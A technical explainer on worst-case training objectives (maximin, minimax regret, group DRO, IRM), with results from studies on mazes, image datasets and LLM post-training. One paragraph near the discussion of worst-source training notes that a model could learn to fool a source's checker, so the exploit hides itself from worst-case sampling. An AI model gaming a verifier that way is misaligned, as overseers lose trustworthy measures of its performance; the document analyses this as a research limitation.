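Every condition in the hopper experiment seems to have been survivable, but maximizing the lowest return fails when one environment allows almost no return. If the best possible return in some environment is $b$, no policy's lowest return can exceed $b$. A policy that earns $b$ there and at least $b$ everywhere else has reached the maximum, and doing better elsewhere doesn't raise its score.

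Maximizing the lowest return can fail in the exact theory too. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) describes a process with two states, where only the second gives a reward. From the first state, one action leads to the second with probability $\xi$ and the other with probability $2\xi$, where $\xi$ can be anything from 0 to 0.5. The second action is better for every $\xi$ above zero. But at $\xi = 0$ neither action leaves the first state, so every policy has a worst-case return of 0 and robust optimization ranks them all equally.

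Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version for policies that can observe which environment they are in. Let $m$ be the best possible return in the hardest environment, and let $c(e, m)$ be the lowest return that a policy can get in environment $e$ without falling below $m$. Their theorem states that some policy with the highest possible minimum earns only $c(e, m)$ in each environment. If $q(e)$ is the share of deployment that environment $e$ takes up, its average return after deployment is

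$$\sum_e q(e)\, c(e, m)$$

No policy can have a minimum return above $m$, and this policy's return never falls below $m$, so it is optimal by the maximin standard. In the cheese mazes, one walled-off piece of cheese makes $m$ equal to 0. A mouse can earn 0 in any maze by staying still, so $c(e, 0)$ is 0 everywhere and staying still is optimal, tied with every other policy. We can't predict from the theorem which of these policies training will find.

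They changed three training methods that keep a buffer of mazes, so that the methods favoured mazes where the policy's latest average return was lowest instead of those with high estimated regret. For most training mixtures, mazes with unreachable cheese came to fill about 80% of the buffer, although only about 18% of the mazes generated with cheese in the corner, and about 7% of those generated with cheese anywhere, were unsolvable. As cheese outside the corner became more common in training, the unsolvable share of the buffer fell to about half. The policies did badly whether or not the cheese was in the corner, and the same methods failed in a second task, with keys and chests.

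Abdel Sadek and colleagues think the failure happened mainly because the adversary found mazes where the policy never received any reward, and so learned nothing. For a weak policy, these include many solvable mazes, so unsolvable mazes are only part of the explanation. Deleting every impossible maze would break the tie in the objective, but early training could still stall on mazes that are too hard for the current policy. Rajeswaran and colleagues use all the runs for the first 100 updates, which addresses the stalling but not the tie.

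If a policy can't tell which environment it is in, an impossible environment can cause a worse problem than a tie between policies. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) shows this in a grid called Lava World, where an agent searches a small platform for a goal it can't observe. The agent loses 1 point per step for up to 20 steps, and stepping into the surrounding lava loses it 15 points and ends the episode. The adversary could put the goal in the lava, and under the maximin objective it learned to do so every time. The agent learned to jump straight into the lava, because searching for all 20 steps would have lost more points. It then failed even when the goal was on the platform and reachable. Domain randomization produced the same behaviour, because most possible goal positions were in lava.

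### Repairs

Lanier and colleagues' remedy is to take the minimum only over environments where success is possible. They call an environment *feasible* if some policy can earn at least a threshold $\lambda$ there, and the objective becomes

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{e \in F_\lambda} V(\pi; e), \qquad F_\lambda = \Big\{e : \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; e) \ge \lambda\Big\}$$

For each environment the adversary proposes, the method trains a separate policy to estimate the best possible return. If the estimate is below $\lambda$, the adversary receives a large penalty, so nobody has to list the feasible environments beforehand. In a small example, the adversary hides a bowl in an easy cabinet, an awkward one or a locked one, and the agent loses points for a failed attempt to fetch it. Under plain maximin, the agent never tries. With a 500-point penalty for using the locked cabinet, the adversary picks the awkward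 one and the agent always tries.

The method was also tested in Lava World and on three simulated robots that an adversary could push hard enough to make the task virtually impossible. It achieved the best worst-case return over the feasible environments, while plain maximin consistently failed on the robots. Domain randomization and minimax regret did well at some thresholds but had weaknesses at others. The comparison somewhat favours the new method because the test measured the quantity it optimizes.

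The threshold only partly solves the problem. If the set includes an environment whose best return is exactly $\lambda$, no policy can have a minimum above $\lambda$, and the objective again gives no reason to do better elsewhere. The method can also mistake a hard but solvable environment for an impossible one if the separate policy fails to learn in it. Training is then steered away from that environment, which may be the one that would have exposed an exploit. The search is also basic, because the method adds three random environments per round instead of training the adversary to find bad ones. If only one maze in ten thousand has its cheese outside the corner, finding the first such maze would take over 3,000 rounds on average.

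Maximizing the average return over the worst fraction of environments, as EPOpt does, helps only if that fraction is larger than the share of impossible environments. In the three invented mazes from the first section, the cheese is in the corner in 97% of training, elsewhere in 2% and unreachable in 1%. Every mouse scores 0 over the worst 1%, where the cheese is always unreachable. Over the worst 3%, the cheese-seeker scores 0.6 and the corner-seeker 0. But if the fraction exceeds 21%, the corner-seeker again scores higher, because common mazes dominate the average. Choosing a fraction between those limits requires knowing roughly how many mazes are impossible and how many distinguish the two mice. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' generator made 18% of its corner mazes unsolvable, so training a competent mouse on the worst tenth of those mazes would give it only unsolvable ones.

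Another option is to divide each return by the best achievable return, so that a policy scores 1 wherever it does as well as possible. This puts easy and hard environments on one scale, but it gives 0/0 for an impossible maze, so the developer still has to exclude such mazes. In a nearly impossible environment, a tiny error in estimating the best return can change the ratio a lot. The ratio also depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. In Lava World all returns are negative, and an agent that earns −10 where −5 was possible would get a ratio of 2, which is higher than the optimal policy's score of 1. Regret subtracts the agent's return from the best achievable return instead of dividing, so it avoids both the 0/0 and the dependence on the zero point.

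Abate and colleagues add a tie-breaker that selects, among the policies with the highest worst-case return, one that no other policy *dominates*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well under all the possible probabilities and better under some. Finding it takes little more computation than solving the robust problem. In the three mazes, this rule would discard the motionless mouse. It would also discard the corner-seeker in favour of a flawless mouse, which does as well when the cheese is in the corner and better when it is elsewhere. But it would not choose the slightly slow cheese-seeker over the corner-seeker, because the corner-seeker is faster when the cheese is in the corner. An exact solver can rely on the tie-breaker, but neural-network training may not benefit from it because it usually stops short of perfection.

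### When a plain minimum is sound

None of these repairs is necessary if every environment is solvable and the best possible returns are close together. Suppose they differ by at most $d$ across the set. Then the policy with the highest minimum return has a highest regret at most $d$ above the lowest that any policy could achieve:

$$\max_e G(\pi_{\text{maximin}}; e) \;\le\; \min_\pi \max_e G(\pi; e) + d$$

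This is because, when the best returns are nearly equal, a policy's shortfall in its worst environment nearly equals its regret there. With only the two solvable mazes, where the best returns are 1 and 0.95, choosing the policy with the highest minimum return can add at most 0.05 to the highest regret.

These conditions are realistic for a short list of named cases, such as a delivery robot that has to cross carpet, tile and wet concrete. The developer can train one specialist policy for each surface and compare their returns. If the specialists do about equally well, the lowest return across surfaces is a fair score for one policy that has to handle all three. If one specialist does far worse, either that surface is too hard or its rewards are on a different scale. For example, a developer would learn almost nothing about the half-cheetah from the minimum over Pinto and colleagues' tasks,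 because even a good swimmer earns only about 350 points and the half-cheetah can earn over 5,000.

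## Distributionally robust optimization over known groups of data

In supervised learning, a plain worst-case score often makes sense, because developers can list the kinds of data that matter and one network can do well on all of them. The network labels examples, such as photographs, instead of acting in an environment. Training lowers its *loss*, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability.

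*Distributionally robust optimization* (DRO) looks for the network with the lowest worst-case loss over a set of data distributions:

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta; (x,y))\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\ell$ for its loss on an example $x$ with label $y$, and "sup" for the highest value over the *uncertainty set* $\mathcal{Q}$, which contains every distribution the developers want the network to handle. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the training distribution, the formula reduces to ordinary training, which minimizes the average loss.

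### From a set of distributions to a list of groups

One common uncertainty set contains every distribution within some distance of the training data. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, warn that such a set can make a network overly pessimistic, because it prepares for distributions that would never occur. They build the set from groups that the developers name beforehand. If the training data mix $m$ groups with distributions $P_1, \dots, P_m$, the set contains every other mixture of the same groups:

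$$\mathcal{Q} = \Big\{\sum_{g=1}^m q_g P_g \;:\; q_g \ge 0,\; \sum_g q_g = 1\Big\}$$

The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the losses on the groups, and a weighted average can't exceed its largest term. The worst mixture therefore puts all its weight on the worst group, and the objective becomes

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta; (x,y))\big]$$

This is *group DRO*. If the return is defined as the negative of the loss, group DRO is the same as the maximin return objective and has the same weakness. A group of photographs too blurred for any network to label would dominate the maximum loss.

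Sagawa and colleagues tested group distributionally robust optimization on three datasets in which an incidental feature correlates with the label. Each group contains the examples that share one label and one value of the feature.

| Dataset | Label | Incidental feature | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
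| CelebA | Blond or dark hair | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither | Words such as "no" and "never" | 206,175 | 1,521 pairs in which the sentence follows and has such a word |

The Waterbirds dataset consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds, with 95% of waterbirds placed on water and 95% of landbirds on land. A network that classifies by background alone gets these birds right and the other 5% wrong. The mismatched groups therefore serve as the environments in which relying on the background fails. Training requires a group label for every example, but the network never receives that label as an input.

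### One update of the algorithm

The algorithm adjusts the network and a set of group weights $q_g$ together:

1. The weights start out equal.
2. At each step, the program picks a group at random, with equal chances, and draws an example from it.
3. It multiplies that group's weight by $e^{\eta_q \ell}$, where $\ell$ is the loss on the example and $\eta_q$ is a small constant. It then rescales all the weights so that they sum to 1.
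4. It updates the network on the example, with a step proportional to the group's new weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell$.

Suppose there are four groups with a weight of 0.25 each, and $\eta_q = 0.1$. The program draws a waterbird on land, and the network assigns the label "waterbird" a probability of only 13.5%, which is a loss of 2.0. The group's weight grows to $0.25 \times e^{0.2} = 0.305$. The four weights now sum to 1.055, so after rescaling this group has 0.289 and each of the others has 0.237. The network's step is therefore about 16% larger than at the old weight. A landbird on land with a loss of 0.1 would have raised its group's weight only to 0.252.

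The differences compound. If the losses stayed at 2.0 in one group and 0.1 in the other three, ten draws from each group would raise the worst group's weight to 0.69. In practice, the network improves on the worst group, so that group's loss falls and its weight stops rising.

An earlier algorithm put all the weight on whichever group had the highest average loss, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. The training time of their version differs from that of ordinary training by less than 5%. They prove that its error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps when the loss is convex, meaning it has a single valley. The loss of a neural network isn't convex, so the proof doesn't cover their experiments.

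Giving small groups a fixed, higher weight would be simpler. For convex losses, some set of fixed weights leads to the DRO solution, but finding those weights requires solving the DRO problem first. Without convexity, such weights may not exist. In a counterexample with two data points, the DRO solution has a worst loss of 0.6, while every choice of weights leads to a solution with a loss of 1.0 on one of the points. For the same reason, no weighting of the environments could rank Dennis and colleagues' generalist above all the specialists.

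### Why DRO sometimes changed nothing

Sagawa and colleagues compared ordinary training with DRO under several settings, using standard pretrained networks for images and text. The table gives the percentage accuracy on new examples from the worst group.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, standard settings | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| DRO, standard settings | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
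| Ordinary, strong penalty | 21.3 | 37.8 | – |
| DRO, strong penalty | 84.6 | 86.7 | – |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| DRO, stopped early | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |
| Ordinary, best settings | 63.7 | 47.8 | 66.4 |
| Fixed weights, best settings | 88.0 | 83.3 | 64.8 |
| DRO, best settings | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 |

Under standard settings, DRO made no difference on CelebA. The networks trained with and without it both learned to label virtually every training photograph correctly, including the blond men. When the loss on every example is close to zero, so are the average loss and the worst group's loss, and the network has minimized both objectives. It can do this by relying on the incidental feature for most examples and memorizing the exceptions, which doesn't help with new photographs of blond men. On Waterbirds, DRO scored 17 points higher even though both networks fitted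 the training data perfectly, so the weights DRO gives to groups can still influence which perfect fit training finds.

The remedy was to stop the network from fitting every training example. The "strong penalty" in the table penalizes large network weights, and it was set to 1,000 times its usual strength on CelebA and 10,000 times on Waterbirds. A network under this constraint has to lose accuracy somewhere, and ordinary training lost it in the small groups. Accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds fell to 35.7% even on the training examples, while DRO kept it at 97.5%. Most of that gain carried over to new photographs. Stopping training early had a similar effect, and it was the only remedy that helped on MultiNLI.

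The rise from 21.3% to 84.6% on Waterbirds overstates DRO's contribution, because the penalty had lowered ordinary training's accuracy from 60.0%. The last three rows are a fairer comparison because each method uses its best settings. DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 28 points on Waterbirds, 41 on CelebA and 11 on MultiNLI, and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Fixed weights did nearly as well on the two image datasets but failed on MultiNLI.

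Part of the gain on Waterbirds came from a correction for group size. When a group is small, a network tends to do much worse on new examples than on training examples, so the correction adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ examples. With $C = 2$, it adds 0.27 to the loss of the group of 56 waterbirds on land, but would add only 0.03 for a group of 3,500. The correction raised worst-group accuracy under the strong penalty from 84.6% to 90.5%. At $C = 4$ it was too large, and performance on larger groups got worse.

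A policy trained on a fixed list of mazes could likewise satisfy a worst-case objective by memorizing the few with cheese outside the corner. Generating new mazes throughout training makes this much harder, but researchers can't generate new examples on demand for most datasets of photographs or text.

### How well the groups must match the problem

The developers don't have to name the incidental feature exactly. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment without gender labels. They split the photographs into 64 groups by hair colour, by whether the person wore lipstick, which is related to gender, and by four attributes chosen as distractions, such as glasses and smiling. DRO reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when it had gender labels and 37.8% for ordinary training.

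Group DRO works less well when the contents of a group change, because its uncertainty set allows any proportions of the groups but assumes that each group looks the same in use as in training. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, tested this with data in which none of the blond men wore glasses in training and all of them did in the test. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 89.3% on the usual split. The drop was much smaller when the waterbirds on land were ducks and other waterfowl in training and seabirds in the test. Group DRO then scored 91.7%, about 2 points below its result on the usual split with corrected labels.

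Jo and colleagues add a second worst case within each group. Before each update, their program shifts the network's internal representation of the example slightly in the direction that raises the loss. Smaller groups get larger shifts, because a few examples represent the whole group poorly. The method scored 72.1% on the blond men with glasses, which is better than 59.8% but well below the 90.4% it scored on the usual split.

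Both results concern features that help in some groups and hurt in others. A feature that helps in every group lowers every group's loss, so minimizing the maximum group loss does not push the network to drop it.

### Training without group labels

Labelling the group of every training example is expensive, so several methods try to find the neglected examples with few or no group labels. CVaR DRO trains on the examples with the highest loss, much as EPOpt trained on the worst tenth of environments. Just Train Twice (JTT) first trains a weaker network, then trains the final network with more weight on the examples the first one got wrong, on the assumption that these come from neglected groups. SSA and PG-DRO use a small labelled set to learn to predict group labels, then apply a form of group DRO. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (Ghosal and Li, 2023) introduced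 PG-DRO, which keeps the predictions as probabilities, so a bird on a muddy shore can count as 60% "on land" and 40% "on water".

Ghosal and Li compared these methods by accuracy on the worst group:

| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 63.2 | 47.2 |
| CVaR DRO | Validation set | 75.9 | 64.4 |
| JTT | Validation set | 86.7 | 81.1 |
| SSA | Validation set | 89.0 | 89.8 |
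| PG-DRO | Validation set | 91.0 | 90.0 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 90.7 | 88.7 |

CVaR DRO gained the least and cut average accuracy on CelebA from 95.6% to 82.5%. High loss alone is a poor way to find a neglected group, perhaps because mislabelled or hard examples also have high loss. Methods that infer the groups matched group DRO with far fewer group labels. PG-DRO scored 89.4% on CelebA using group labels for 988 photographs, compared with the 182,637 labelled photographs used by group DRO.

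All of these methods still use group labels in the validation set, a separate set of examples for choosing settings and deciding when to stop training. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) found that group labels matter more there than in training. Someone therefore still has to suspect that networks may rely on the background before anyone can check which network ignores it.

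### Balancing the data or retraining the last layer

Idrissi and colleagues also questioned whether the worst-case objective is necessary. They balanced the classes or groups, by discarding examples from the large ones or giving the small ones more weight, and then trained as usual. This performed as well as the best specialized methods of the time, with faster training and no extra settings to tune.

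Discarding examples has an advantage over reweighting them in networks large enough to fit all their training data. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) reports that making such networks larger raised the worst group's error under reweighting but lowered it when examples were discarded. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, while a network too small to fit all the data, trained with reweighting, had 25.6% at almost the same average error. The likely reason is that a large network can memorize the exceptions whatever their weight, whereas in a balanced subset the incidental feature no longer predicts the label. However, balancing Waterbirds completely would leave only 224 of its 4,795 photographs.

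*Deep feature reweighting* discards less. Developers train a network in the ordinary way, freeze everything except its last layer, and refit that layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group, as described in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023). The earlier layers turn a photograph into a list of features, and the last layer decides how much each feature counts. Kirichenko (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, reports that this matched the best results on standard benchmarks and made large image models rely much less on backgrounds and textures after a few minutes on one graphics processor.

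If retraining only the last layer is enough, the network had already learned to recognize the bird but was giving the background too much weight. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) points out that networks sometimes discard important features before the last layer, and reports better worst-group accuracy from retraining on features from all layers. In Jo and colleagues' comparison, a version of last-layer retraining that reused the training data came within half a point of group DRO on Waterbirds (90.2% versus 90.6%) but fell well behind on CelebA (80.7% versus 89.3%).

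### A 2026 comparison with very little data

Most of these results come from datasets with dozens to thousands of examples in the smallest group. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested a harder setting with five image tasks, including smiling faces with a watermark and tissue slides from two hospitals with different colour casts. Four tasks had two versions each, making nine datasets. In eight of them, each neglected group had only eight training images and two validation images. The ninth, microscope images of ovarian follicles, had 93 training images in its smallest group.

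They started from networks that already relied on the incidental feature and tried to correct them with group DRO, last-layer retraining and three methods built on tools for explaining a network's decisions. P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the feature and removes it. RR-ClArC penalizes the network for responding to that direction. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) alters each image until the network changes its answer, and then a teacher judges whether the correct answer changed too. If only the incidental feature changed, such as a watermark, the altered image joins the training data with its original label.

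Averaged over the nine datasets, with correct group labels where a method needs them, the results in per cent were:

| Method | Mean accuracy across groups | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7 | 22.3 |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8 | 35.8 |
| Group DRO | 71.3 | 48.4 |
| P-ClArC | 75.2 | 47.9 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9 | 60.5 |
| CFKD | 84.1 | 63.4 |

CFKD ranked first on mean accuracy across groups in six of the nine datasets, and RR-ClArC came second overall. The ranking varied by task. On one version of the tissue slides, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 75.6%, while CFKD lowered it to 36.2%.

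The comparison puts the older methods at a disadvantage. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it had to correct networks that mostly already fit their training images perfectly, which left little loss to reduce. Last-layer retraining normally uses fresh examples, but here it reused old ones, usually 32 in total. CFKD had help that the others lacked, because its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert. With only two validation images per neglected group, choosing the best settings was partly luck. The study is stronger evidence that group DRO works poorly with eight examples than that it is weak in general.

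Delzer and Bender also tried to generate the group labels automatically by clustering maps of the image regions that influenced each decision. This gave usable labels for five of the nine datasets. On some tissue slides, the clustering revealed a black bar across the image that by chance appeared in only one class. Nobody had listed that feature, and group DRO over the intended groups would not have targeted it.

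### Worst-source training of language models

Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, applied the same idea to language models after they had learned to predict text. They trained the models on mathematics problems, which they grouped by how often the model currently solved them. A problem changes groups as the model improves, so nobody has to label anything.

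They built on a reinforcement learning method called GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to each problem. An answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the average reward for that problem, divided by the spread of the rewards, and training makes answers with positive advantages more likely. The first of their two methods, Prompt-GDRO, keeps a running average of the loss in each group and multiplies the advantages by a weight that grows exponentially with that average. In an idealized version, this minimizes a smoothed maximum of the group losses $L_b$:

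$$\frac{1}{\eta}\log \sum_{b=1}^{B} e^{\eta L_b(\theta)}$$

This exceeds the true maximum by at most $\log B/\eta$. With ten groups and $\eta = 10$, that is 0.23.

Impossible problems do less harm here than the walled-off mazes did under maximin training. If every answer to a problem fails, all the answers earn the same reward, so each has an advantage of zero, which stays zero however heavily the problem is weighted. Late in training, most of the weight went to problems that the model already solved fairly often.

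The second method, Rollout-GDRO, varies the number of answers per problem across groups instead of the weights, keeping the average at four. The noise in the update is smallest when that number is proportional to the square root of a group's variance, so a group with four times the variance should get twice as many answers per problem.

Panaganti and colleagues tested both methods on models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, measuring the share of problems with at least one correct answer in eight attempts. Prompt-GDRO raised this share from 50.7% to 55.7% for the 1.7-billion model, from 56.3% to 63.7% for the 4-billion model and from 62.0% to 67.6% for the 8-billion model. Rollout-GDRO raised it by about as much. These figures come from each run's best checkpoint and describe overall performance, not performance on the worst group. In a smaller test of Prompt-GDRO, single-attempt accuracy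 on the worst group rose from 33.9% to 39.6%.

Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*, keep fixed groups, namely the sources of the training data, such as coding, science and multilingual text. The worst source changes during training, on average 20 to 41 times per thousand steps depending on the type of training. Measuring the loss on every source at every step would be slow. Their algorithm, DUCB-OGD, observes only the source it has just trained on and has two parts:

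- The sampler chooses the source $k$ with the highest value of $\hat\mu_k + c/\sqrt{N_k}$. Here $\hat\mu_k$ is an average of past losses that favours recent ones, $N_k$ counts past visits with the same discount, and $c$ is a constant.
- The optimizer takes an ordinary gradient step on a batch from that source.

The second term makes the sampler return to sources it hasn't sampled recently. If the discount is 0.9 per step, ten steps without sampling a source cut its $N_k$ to 35% of its earlier value and raise the term by 69%.

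The "regret" in the paper's title differs from the mouse's regret. It adds up, over all training steps, how far the model's loss on its worst source exceeds the lowest worst-source loss any model could achieve. This subtracts the same number for every source, so a source that is hard for every model still counts as the worst, as it does under maximin return. AutoMixAlign, a rival method, is closer to the mouse's regret because it trains a specialist model on each source and measures how far the main model's loss exceeds the specialist's.

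Zang and colleagues compared DUCB-OGD with sampling all sources equally in three types of training: imitating example answers, learning from preferences between pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning with GRPO. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Training and model | Worst source, equal sampling | Worst source, DUCB-OGD | Average, equal sampling | Average, DUCB-OGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, Qwen2.5-7B | 27.2 | 28.5 | 39.4 | 37.9 |
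| Imitation, Llama3.1-8B | 22.1 | 24.2 | 26.0 | 25.3 |
| Preferences, Qwen2.5-3B | 76.8 | 79.3 | 80.5 | 81.6 |
| Preferences, Llama3.2-3B | 73.8 | 77.4 | 81.1 | 81.9 |
| GRPO on puzzles, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.9 | 21.8 | 29.0 | 28.7 |
| GRPO on common sense, GLM4-9B | 77.9 | 84.9 | 84.1 | 87.7 |

The worst source improved in all six settings, by 1.4 to 7.0 points, but the average fell in three. DUCB-OGD had the best worst-source result in five settings. In the sixth, preference training of Qwen2.5-3B, a version of AutoMixAlign did best with 80.3%, but it had to train a specialist for every source first. DUCB-OGD added almost no time per step. Zang and colleagues repeated the Qwen2.5-3B comparison three times and found a gain of 2.6 points, give or take 1.0, so the smallest gains in the table could be noise.

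These experiments show that worst-source training can even out a model's performance across kinds of data. They don't test whether it prevents exploits, because both teams treated the rewards and reference answers as correct. If a model learns to fool the checker for one source, its reward there rises and the source looks solved, so a sampler that favors the lowest-scoring source may even shift training away from the exploited one. Catching the exploit would take a second score that the same trick can't raise, such as one from a different verifier.

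## What a worst-case score cannot detect: exploits that pay in every training environment

Suppose a network can label images by one of two rules, using either shape or colour. Shape gives the right label 75% of the time in every environment. Colour gives the right label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in another. In deployment the link between colour and label reverses, so colour is right only 10% of the time. Regret here is how far a rule's accuracy falls below that of the better rule in the same environment.

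| Rule | Training A | Training B | Deployment | Lowest accuracy in training | Highest regret in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the colour | 90 | 80 | 10 | 80 | 0 |
| Follow the shape | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 15 |

Colour is the more accurate feature in both training environments, so it scores better on the average, the minimum and regret, and no other way of combining the two results can count against it.

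Adding a third training environment in which colour is right 30% of the time reverses the choice. Colour's lowest accuracy drops to 30% and its highest regret rises to 45 points, while shape stays at 75% and 15 points. Shape would also have the higher average accuracy if each environment supplied a third of the images, but colour would have the higher average if the third environment supplied less than about 18% of them. The two worst-case scores don't depend on that share.

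For regret to select shape, colour's accuracy in the third environment also has to fall below 60%. If colour were right 65% of the time there, the minimum would select shape, but regret would still select colour, because colour's highest regret would be 10 points and shape's would be 15.

Trained networks follow much the same pattern. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues built a dataset called Colored MNIST with these percentages in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). The network has to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so even a network that reads every digit perfectly is right only 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green to agree with its label at the chosen rate. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) compares methods trained on different sets of these environments and tests them where colour is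 right 10% of the time. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| How often colour is right in each training environment | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 80% | 26.5 | 26.0 |
| 90%, 80%, 70% | 16.3 | 36.4 |
| 90%, 80%, 20% | 52.6 | 71.4 |

When the training environments included one that clearly broke the colour cue, group DRO came close to the 75% ceiling and beat ordinary training by 19 points. Without such an environment, it scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Even the first row overstates performance, because each method's settings were chosen using images from the test environment. When settings were chosen by accuracy in the training environments, both methods scored 10.0%, the same as following the colour alone.

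### Why the worst case can't go beyond the training environments

Arjovsky and colleagues explain this failure with a short argument. They write the worst-case objective as

$$\min_f \max_e \big[R^e(f) - r_e\big]$$

where $R^e(f)$ is the average loss of predictor $f$ in training environment $e$ and $r_e$ is a fixed baseline for that environment. If all the baselines are zero, this is the group DRO objective. If each baseline is the lowest loss that any predictor can achieve in that environment, it is minimax regret. The argument therefore covers both worst-case rules:

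1. Let $M$ stand for the largest value of $R^e(f) - r_e$. The problem is then to make $M$ as small as possible while keeping $R^e(f) - r_e \le M$ in every environment.
2. If the losses are differentiable and the constraints meet a standard regularity condition, the solution $f^*$ comes with a weight $\lambda_e \ge 0$ for each environment. The weights sum to 1, and only environments tied for worst can have a positive weight.
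3. At the solution, the weighted gradients of the losses cancel out. The baselines disappear from this equation because they are constants:

$$\sum_e \lambda_e \nabla R^e(f^*) = 0$$

The worst-case solution is therefore a stationary point of some weighted average of the training losses, meaning that no small change to the predictor alters that average to first order. If the losses are convex, this point minimizes the average, so worst-case training only chooses the weights. If they are not convex, the point may not be a minimum, which makes Sagawa and colleagues' counterexample to fixed weights possible.

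Reweighting the training environments can't help if the incidental feature is more accurate under every weighting. In the first example, colour's average accuracy is between 80% and 90% for any mixture of the two training environments, so it is always more accurate than shape.

Arjovsky and colleagues give an example with numbers instead of images. A cause $X_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$. The quantity to predict, $Y$, is $X_1$ plus noise of the same variance, and $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$, equal to $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. The best linear prediction from both is

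$$\hat Y = \frac{1}{\sigma^2+1}\,X_1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}\,X_2$$

If $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other, the coefficient on $X_2$ is 0.91 in the first and 0.95 in the second, and any mixture of the two gives a coefficient between those values. If something in deployment fixes $X_2$ at a million, the prediction is wrong by more than 900,000. Predicting from $X_1$ alone would avoid this error, but no weighting of the two environments produces that predictor. Worst-case training prepares a predictor for environments that lie between the ones in the training set, and this deployment environment lies far outside them.

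### Looking for relationships that stay the same

In the colour example, colour's reliability changes between the two training environments while shape's doesn't, a clue that the worst-case scores don't capture. A network that reports its confidence should be 90% confident in one environment and 80% in the other if it sees only colour, but 75% confident in both if it sees only shape.

*Invariant risk minimization* (IRM), Arjovsky and colleagues' alternative, turns this clue into a constraint. It splits the predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which extracts features from the input, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. The same classifier must be the best possible one in every training environment:

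$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e$$

A representation that keeps only colour violates the constraint, because the best classifier for it differs between environments. Solving this problem exactly is hard, since each constraint contains an optimization of its own. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraints with a penalty of strength $\beta$:

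$$\min_\Phi \sum_e \Big[R^e(\Phi) + \beta\, \big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi)\big\|^2\Big]$$

Here $w$ is a single number that scales the network's confidence. The penalty is positive if changing $w$ slightly from 1 would lower the loss in some environment. A network that follows colour with 85% confidence is penalised in both environments, because it should be more confident in one and less confident in the other.

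On Colored MNIST, the original experiment gave these accuracies in per cent:

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible without colour | 75 | 75 |

IRM lowered the training score by about 17 points and raised the test score by 50. Its test score was within about six points of that of a network given no colour information, even though nobody had specified which feature IRM should ignore.

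For linear problems with $d$ inputs and a representation that keeps $r$ independent features, Arjovsky and colleagues' theory of IRM needs more than $d - r + d/r$ training environments to guarantee that a relationship that holds in all of them also holds elsewhere. With ten inputs and five features, that means at least eight. The environments must also differ enough, which rules out random splits of one dataset. Arjovsky and colleagues had no such theorem for neural networks, although two environments were enough in the digit experiment.

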